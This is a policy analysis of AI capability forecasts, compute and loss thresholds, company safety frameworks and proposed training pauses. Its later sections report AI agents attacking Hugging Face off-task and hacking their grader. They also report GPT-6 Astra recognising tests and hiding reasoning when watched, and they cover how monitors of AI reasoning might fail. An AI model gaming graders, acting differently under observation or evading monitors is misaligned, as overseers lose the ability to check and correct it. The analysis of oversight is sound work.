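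The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods use data from Anthropic or METR's estimate, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. A further problem with the last row is that the 1.7-fold acceleration was rare in the model's simulations, so the new forecast comes from a small and unusual part of its output. Observing something so unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but could not reach strong conclusions.

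Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lifland had given the superhuman researcher a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. To justify raising that to 50%, the report would have to be nearly six times as likely if the milestone is that close as if it isn't. It may have been, but METR's own range was wide, and Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much". A forecast that moves three years because of one such estimate could easily move back if METR revised it.

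Zvi Mowshowitz argued that forecasters should have shortened their timelines earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. He also thought some had now shortened them too much, and put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

Like the AI Futures Project, other forecasters have revised their dates. After GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research moved his dates later, writing in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that fully automated AI research before 2028 would probably need a large break in the trend. Early in 2026, several models in a row beat his expectations, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people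 at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Forecasters seem to give the latest few models a lot of weight, so their dates move later after a slow year and earlier after a fast one.

### Which way the errors ran

Forecasts have mostly underestimated progress on tasks whose results a program can check, with SWE-bench Verified the main exception. Scores on MATH and Cybench, and the time horizon, all rose faster than expected. The errors were largest when forecasters had little trend to extrapolate or distrusted the one they had.

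Forecasts of how AI would affect work and politics have more often been too fast. By late 2025, AI had sped up software research much less than *AI 2027* predicted, and by August 2026 there was no sign of the national project it predicted in China. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that the time horizons in the original scenario were more than 100 times as long as those on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. *AI 2027* had warned that there might be a large gap.

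Revenue doesn't fit the pattern. The 421 forecasters predicted half the actual revenue for 2025. But Leopold Aschenbrenner's rough projection of around $100 billion a year was too high. In 2024 he had extended trends in compute and methods to predict AI as good as a human researcher by 2027. *Situational awareness: a two year scorecard* found actual revenue well below his projection in June 2026. METR's November assessment may be another exception. If it is right, the forecasters who had lowered their estimates of AI's help with research after 2025 lowered them too far.

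The case for using a simple trend instead of judgement is strongest when the benchmark has already begun to rise, the forecast is for about a year ahead, and the slope comes from the most recent models. On Cybench, people who ignored the trend did worse, and METR's recent rate predicted well for 14 months. There is very little evidence outside these conditions. Steinhardt's forecasters were far off after one year of a four-year forecast. METR's prediction that AI would automate many month-long software tasks by 2030 isn't due yet, and neither are the main claims of *AI 2027*. Anyone who extends a trend three years towards a dangerous threshold is using a method whose accuracy almost nobody has measured that far ahead.

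A good record of predicting benchmark scores also can't settle the largest disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away, while Lifland has predicted much earlier dates. Epoch AI notes that people who expect it late need not expect slower progress on benchmarks. They may think high scores are weaker evidence of when AI will be able to do everything people do. In Epoch AI's survey of 2025 forecasts, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the scores about equally well.

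## Which limits in law and company policy already rest on these measurements?

Some rules for AI developers already apply when a model passes a specified amount of training compute or shows a specified ability. Most require the developer to test the model, secure it and report on it, and very few stop anyone from training a model.

### Compute lines in law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets the lowest of the main compute thresholds. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to society, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. According to Heim and Koessler, the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers. The developer can also try to show that its model is an exception. It must notify the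 Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, so this duty can begin during training. The Commission can make a developer withdraw a model from the market, but only through a separate decision.

American lines have mostly been at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and most of them are gone.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What it asked of developers above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
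| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, safety tests and security | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10<sup>26</sup> | Write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down | Vetoed |
| AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> | Get a licence to send the model's parameters to many countries | Commerce Department announced its repeal in May 2025 |
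| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |

The heaviest duties in SB 53 fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish, among other things, how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. The law therefore uses compute and revenue to determine which companies must have capability thresholds, but lets those companies choose the thresholds.

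The thresholds also differ in which compute they count. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, most estimates of training compute cover only the main text-prediction run, while the EU's total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The difference was small when post-training took about 1% of the compute. But if a developer now spends 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on text prediction and the same amount on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> is above the EU threshold. The same model is below the threshold under the method that Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024.

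### How many models will pass the lines

Regulators need to know how many models they will have to supervise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number in three steps.

1. They projected the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of 3.4-fold, from a detailed study of chip supply and spending, and 6.3-fold, from historical data, with three times as much weight on the study.
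2. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes by extending the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it.

| Line (FLOP) | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
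|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of models above the higher threshold would rise about fortyfold in under four years. Kumar and Manning warn that these figures aren't forecasts of how many models the law will cover. The number covered in the EU could be lower, because some models will never be available there and others may not count as general-purpose. It could also be higher, because a company that modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own. The forecast uses a database of notable models, so it probably misses some, especially smaller ones.

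Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast under that definition stays at 14 to 16 models a year up to 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a model could stop being covered without becoming any safer. For example, if somebody trained a model with 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a model the size of Grok 4 would no longer be covered.

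### Is compute a good first filter?

Heim and Koessler argue that compute suits regulators' needs because it can be measured early and cheaply, and outsiders can confirm it without learning trade secrets. Developers can't easily cheat by using less compute, because that generally produces a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. Tests of ability are a better guide to risk but come later and are harder to carry out. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to decide which models to examine, and the results of the examination to choose the safeguards.

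Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, argues that without compute thresholds as a filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests on every new model, that only the largest companies could afford them, and that most of the tests would be on models that obviously pose no serious threat.

The best-known case against compute lines is by Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker, a computer scientist, makes several objections:

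- Small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters.
- Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a line is in the right place.
- The rules leave out details of how to count FLOP, which gives developers loopholes.
- None of the policies explained why its line was at 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup>. When Hooker wrote, no model in use had passed the American line.

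The first objection is weaker than it looks because it compares parameter counts, not training compute. Falcon 180B has 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but its developers used about 3.5 trillion training tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and Llama-3 8B about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, a fivefold difference, and neither was near a legal threshold. Llama-3 8B also came out seven months later, so better methods explain some of the rest.

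Hooker's second objection has more support, because many abilities have proved hard to predict from scale. But a filter only has to make it unlikely that a dangerous model will fall below the threshold, which doesn't require predicting abilities. A dangerous model can fall below the threshold in two ways.

Some specialised models need little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model. When researchers set it to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons, in under six hours. A compute threshold set for general-purpose models would miss such a model, which is why the 2023 executive order set a much lower threshold for biology.

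Better methods also let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, which can bring them below a fixed line. By the same article's estimate, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above the EU line. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer could match GPT-4 from below the line a year later.

As compute grows, a fixed compute threshold therefore covers more models each year, including many far behind the frontier, yet it misses models below it that have gained abilities once found only in covered models. Heim and Koessler accept that regulators will have to move the threshold, but say it isn't obvious in which direction. Hooker would have it adjust automatically to the models released each year, and would combine compute with several measures of performance in an index. The index would be closer to what regulators care about, but they couldn't calculate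 most of it until the model was finished.

### When a company's own threshold is met

Companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds that determine what safeguards a model needs. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. These ratings depend mainly on tests, but in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a forecast can also trigger the threshold for AI-accelerated research.

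Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI progress to double in speed, and the policy defines this closely:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as would take two years at the baseline.
- The comparison is both with the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without it.
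- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to speed up progress even more.

Measured progress alone did not settle whether the first condition had been met. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators showed acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's own later estimate was 1.9, with an error range many times wider than the gap between that estimate and the threshold. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the new assessment in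 November and thought the threshold had been crossed.

Anthropic announced its decision in the prospectus for its stock market listing. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

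The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The case for acting on an expected doubling is that benchmark scores reflect finished research, so a company that waits until the scores clearly show the doubling will by then have been working at the faster pace for months.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions had also kept forecasts for its future models out of METR's published assessment. Anthropic's private judgement led to the more cautious answer here, but under the same wording a less cautious company could decide that it expected no doubling, and outsiders couldn't check that either. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development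 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands in relation to its policy.

### What Anthropic did next

None of the measures Zinner lists for this threshold is a halt. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and regular checks of whether its models' goals match its intentions. Another goal was to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It met a version of this goal for biological weapons safeguards on 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

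On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. He said no incident had prompted the delay and described it as a way to hold the company to a higher standard. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety work, on top of the dozens it had already moved, and had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

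Anthropic will also try a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), a mathematical statistician, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that once AI begins to improve itself, reaching extreme capability will take six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days each time would add 84 days, and Amodei's 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may lengthen it.

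### The EU's duty to forecast

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define tiers for each systemic risk, usually based on model capabilities. They must then forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached.

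The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Developers may draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates they make with other companies. They must justify the estimate, including their assumptions and the uncertainties.

The code doesn't prescribe a method or a standard of accuracy, so the quality of these forecasts will depend on how demanding the Commission's AI Office is. A good justification would show how the date changes with the assumptions. For example, the earlier calculations for one-month software tasks ranged from 5 to 28 months, depending on the starting point and the doubling time. A developer that reported only the middle of that range would be hiding most of the uncertainty. The AI Office receives each signatory's full framework and can compare the forecasts in it with what happens. The public may see only a summary, which developers must publish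 only if it helps to assess or reduce the risks.

The code also contains something close to a conditional pause. Signatories may continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and they must act if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. In principle, a forecast could therefore oblige a developer to hold a model back, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

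### Lines that would stop training

Setting a threshold in the wrong place matters more if crossing it is illegal. A developer whose harmless model passes the EU threshold has to do some unnecessary testing, but under a ban it couldn't train the model at all.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes several American proposals of this type from 2024, none of which became law. Four senators, led by Mitt Romney, suggested requiring developers above a compute threshold to get a licence before releasing a model. The proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act would have required developers of the largest models to get a permit before training them. Other proposals would have banned training above an upper threshold, except by an international safety consortium or developers with strong evidence of safety.

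*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button". One co-author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. Chips would contain tamper-proof limits on how many operations they could contribute to a training run, or would need regular licences to keep working. Governments would keep a register of chips, check buyers' identities, and control exports and production.

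Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute to capability tests as the trigger because a test can find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. They would still use tests to adjust the compute limit. If a new model matched the previous best score with a third of the compute, for instance, regulators might lower a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to about 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. These adjustments would account for better methods, but only after somebody had used them. The researchers acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready and that the political will may not exist.

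Deciding where to set the ceiling is harder. A ceiling at the EU's line would ban training runs a fiftieth the size of Grok 4's. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty with a still lower ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is far below the compute used to train models that companies already sell, so the treaty wouldn't depend on a forecast of when a particular ability will appear. A ceiling just above today's largest models would be less disruptive, but its supporters would need an accurate curve from compute to dangerous ability to show that the danger begins there. No government has adopted either kind of ceiling.

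Amodei's proposal sets its limits by capability. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would check the assessments. If a model reached a certain capability level without safety and security to match, regulators could stop its training or release. Regulators could also extend the 60-to-90-day waiting period. No US federal law gives a regulator these powers, and Amodei describes the proposal as an early outline.

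The waiting period would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, so lawmakers would have to define "much more capable." A capability index such as the AECI is the obvious measure, but the AECI includes benchmarks that only Anthropic can run. A regulator would need its own index or would have to accept a score from the company it regulates.

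## Could AI companies agree on a loss score they will not pass?

A limit shared by several companies needs a measure they can all calculate. The conditional pause that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed on 22 November 2026 would use loss, or log-perplexity. To support the idea, OpenAI published the scores of its models back to GPT-3.5. The proposal is the clearest attempt so far to turn a scaling curve into a limit.

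### The published scores

Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over every token in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Suppose a model gives the next four tokens in a line of code probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50% and 10%. The four losses are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 0.83. A second model that gives the last token 15% and matches the first model on the rest averages 0.73. Tokens that every model predicts well add little to the total, so the score falls mainly when a model improves on the ones that are hard to predict.

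OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The last column of the table converts each score into perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would give the same score.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
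| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.2 | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Unreleased model | about 0.73 | 2.1 |

Most of the models that OpenAI released between early 2023 and late 2025 scored close to 0.90. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores, leaving out the unreleased model. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, though it says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models.

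### From the curve to a limit

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a score of about 0.76 and began to get one groundbreaking result after another. Based on these results and the hacking skills of models scoring below 0.8, Pachocki forecasts further unknown abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects that in this range today's methods of checking a model's alignment will work less well and models will recognise tests more often.

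OpenAI may be close to the window. At the 2026 rate, it would get from GPT-6.2's score to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 in about six. Starting from the unreleased model, it would take two to four months. At the rate before 2026, getting there from GPT-6.2 would take about three years.

Pachocki seems most worried about AI's ability to do research on pretraining, the main text-prediction phase. If AI can suddenly solve long-open problems in mathematics, it might produce a similar run of improvements to pretraining as early as 2027, and Pachocki doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Boaz Barak, also at OpenAI, described a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss score and models with lower scores are better at having clever ideas.

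Developers would not pass a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's checks on written reasoning. They would then agree on further limits in the same way. The post gives no value for the first limit and no starting date. It also doesn't specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, which Reuters pointed out, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

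A limit on loss has one large advantage over a limit on training compute, because loss improves when methods improve. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and many with far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to the proposal. A limit at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the level in California's law, would miss most of those models however capable they were. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made a similar argument in a personal capacity, unsure that perplexity is the right measure but convinced that it is better than compute alone.

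Developers can also measure loss throughout a training run. Using forecasts like the one OpenAI made for GPT-4, they could often predict before an expensive run starts whether it will pass the agreed limit.

### How good is the inference?

Thirteen models from one company is a small sample, and the models near 0.90 can't show what happens at other values. The claim that abilities appear as loss falls therefore depends on a few loss values: 0.99, 0.91, somewhere below 0.8, and 0.76.

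OpenAI's compute, staff and use of reinforcement learning also grew over the same four years. Plotting the same abilities against the company's electricity costs would probably put them in the same order. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but asks how much of the link with the score exists because "everything is always improving over time".

Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had foreseen it. Pachocki has at least stated the next claim in advance, but it would be hard to prove wrong. Some impressive new ability will very likely appear in 2027 whatever happens to loss, so seeing one between 0.68 and 0.70 would be weak confirmation. A better test would be to name the ability beforehand, or to find a model that reached the same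 loss by a different route and check whether it has the same abilities.

The most serious problem is that the score leaves out post-training. This table shows the loss of four OpenAI models and their results on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, as IT之家 reports them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
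| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, but the index rose 22 points, about a year and a half of progress at Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the much more capable o3 through. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost identical losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

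Someone who watched only OpenAI's loss would therefore have missed the last big acceleration in AI capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% that October. OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat until 2026. However, an Effective Altruism Forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, suggests that the two accelerations may share a measurement artefact, because the choice of benchmarks depends heavily on the models. The post also compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not linearly, so equal drops in loss need not bring equal gains in ability.

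Pachocki's answer to the problem of post-training is that pretraining creates the abilities, and reinforcement learning and prompting draw them out. GPT-4 could already reason usefully in steps, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. Loss would then measure a model's potential, and o3 would make better use of the potential GPT-4o already had.

That may well be true, but it makes a limit harder to set. A base model with a loss score of 0.90 supported a chatbot in 2023 and a strong reasoner in 2025, and nobody could have worked out from the score that the reasoner was possible. Whoever sets the limit has to guess what later techniques will get out of models that stay within it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) raised a similar problem when governments were writing rules around the scale of pretraining just as companies turned to reasoning at run time.

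### Is the steep drop real?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small. Small samples are noisy, but much of the noise should cancel when OpenAI compares models, because they are all tested on the same text. A small sample from a single codebase can still be unrepresentative in a way that favours newer models.

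The *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens, can create an artefact because log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose a tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte file into 300 tokens and a model averages 0.90 on them, for a total loss of 270. A different tokenizer cuts the file into 250 longer tokens. A model that predicts the file exactly as well still has a total loss of 270, but its average is now 1.08.

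OpenAI changed to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Larger vocabularies tend to produce fewer, longer tokens, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the switch, GPT-4o's score would look worse beside GPT-4's than it should. The curve would then understate progress from 2023 and 2024, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was. A tokenizer change can't explain the fall from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2's 0.76 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again between those two models.

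The choice of text could matter more. If OpenAI has been training its models on a growing share of code, their loss on code will fall faster than their loss on other text. Pachocki concedes a similar problem in a footnote, calling code a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on, and suggests comparing them with modern models on general text. Publishing a second curve for general text would show whether the 2026 drop appears there too.

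### Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that the company's new base model, MAI-Base-2, had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, which OpenAI had let Microsoft use. This is close to the loss of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two scores are directly comparable because the models use the same tokenizer. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Microsoft pretrained it on 16,000 Nvidia chips in 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026).

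Microsoft had not finished the model's post-training when it announced the end of pretraining in October. The finished model will be a useful test of Pachocki's claim. If loss largely determines what a model can become, Microsoft should be able to make it roughly as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suleyman called access to OpenAI's test text a special case and suggested that companies with different tokenizers might have to report *bits per byte*. A tester calculates this by dividing the total loss by ln 2, which converts it to bits, and then dividing by the number of bytes in the text. For the 1,000-byte file, both tokenizers give 0.39 bits per byte.

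Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) explains the mathematics. In an invented example, one model gives the right answer to each of two yes-or-no questions a probability of 51%. It gets both right, with an average loss of 0.67. Another model gives the right answers probabilities of 99% and 45%. It gets one wrong, yet its average loss is only 0.40 because it was so confident in the right answer to the first question. This is a good reason not to rank two models with similar scores by loss alone, but a less convincing explanation for a fall as large as the one from 0.90 to 0.76.

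Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do so. Anthropic had said it preferred tests of capability, but Mowshowitz complained that it hadn't named any. He also thought securities law might keep the company silent until 14 December, because it had recently listed on the stock market.

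Anthropic replied ten days before that date. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but considers it a flawed basis for a limit.

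Part of the objection is the gap between loss and ability in the o3 table. Kaplan also worries that developers under a limit could get more out of reinforcement learning instead, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic's automated tests found less misaligned behaviour in its larger models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so limiting pretraining might sacrifice the safer kind of progress. Kaplan adds that this trend is hard to interpret because models increasingly recognise tests. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's points, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

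Kaplan wants several measures used together. According to IT之家, they include capability indexes applied after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. These measures cover much more than loss does, but the list has no single number at which a developer would have to stop. By early December, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had published loss figures, but none had named a value it would not pass.

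### What a shared score would need

Measuring loss in bits per byte removes the tokenizer problem, but the companies would still need a common text. OpenAI can't own it permanently, because its rivals would have to trust that OpenAI had never trained on the text or anything like it. An independent body could hold a large secret collection of code and several kinds of writing, and report a separate score for each kind. It could publish each portion on retiring it, so that anyone could check the scores of models with downloadable parameters. Scoring a few old models on both the retired text and its replacement would keep scores comparable over time.

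If comparisons between two companies are off by 3%, a score of 0.70 is uncertain by about 0.02, which is seven weeks of progress at the 2026 rate and almost a year at the earlier rate. A given error also covers a larger difference in ability near the floor, whose value is unknown. An agreement would therefore need a margin, so that a developer had to stop and submit to an independent check somewhat before the limit.

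The agreement would also have to define which model is tested. Pachocki admits that new methods can blur the boundary between training phases. A developer could leave some code out of pretraining, score poorly enough to stay within the limit, and add the code in a later phase. One remedy would be to count the lowest loss that any saved version of the model reached in any training phase. To verify that, outsiders would have to work inside the company, with access to the saved versions and training records. Anthropic has begun to work with resident evaluators, who could in principle do this, but its redactions to METR's report show how much of the result might stay private.

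Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, so a second trigger would have to cover the finished model. An index score is the obvious candidate, and the limit would apply as soon as a model reached either trigger. Under this rule, o3's score of 149 would have counted even though its loss had barely moved. But index scores are available only after most of the training is over, so this trigger would limit a model's use more than its training.

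The monitoring milestone needs as much work as the score, and it has no agreed unit. Testers could plant known misbehaviour in a model's work and count how much of it the monitors catch, with a fixed allowance for false alarms. The result might not hold for stronger models. IT之家 reports that Kaplan concedes stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. He still expects monitors to keep catching specific offences, such as escaping a test environment, if developers improve the monitors as the models grow. But monitors that catch 95% of planted misbehaviour in a model with a score of 0.76 might catch much less at 0.70, so testers would have to repeat the exercise at each new limit.

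## How sure must a forecast be to justify a halt?

Suppose the companies did agree on a score, a test text and an auditor. They would still need a reason to stop at that score. The argument from a forecast to a halt has four premises:

1. The curve reaches a dangerous threshold by a certain date with a certain probability.
2. Crossing the threshold without safeguards risks severe harm.
3. The safeguards will not be ready by then.
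4. A halt costs less than the harm it averts.

A scaling curve can help predict when a model will gain a capability, but not what people will do with that model, how good the safeguards will be or what people would lose from a halt. For example, extending METR's time horizons to one-month tasks shows only roughly when a model will manage such a task. Even for dates, these curves have a good record only about a year ahead.

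### Evidence on harm, safeguards and cost

The evidence that crossing a threshold would do harm comes from threat models, trials with novices and real incidents. The most discussed incident happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the grader marking their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can behave this way, but weak evidence about how much damage they could do. Amodei's estimate that a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage is his own judgement.

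*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. The testers found that Astra could tell it was in a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

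This shows that two important safeguards were not ready for one model, but it doesn't show when they will be. None of the forecasts described so far includes a comparable curve for safeguards. The closest figure measures effort. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 6% of its research and development compute had recently gone to safety work, according to a Greek news report, Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*.

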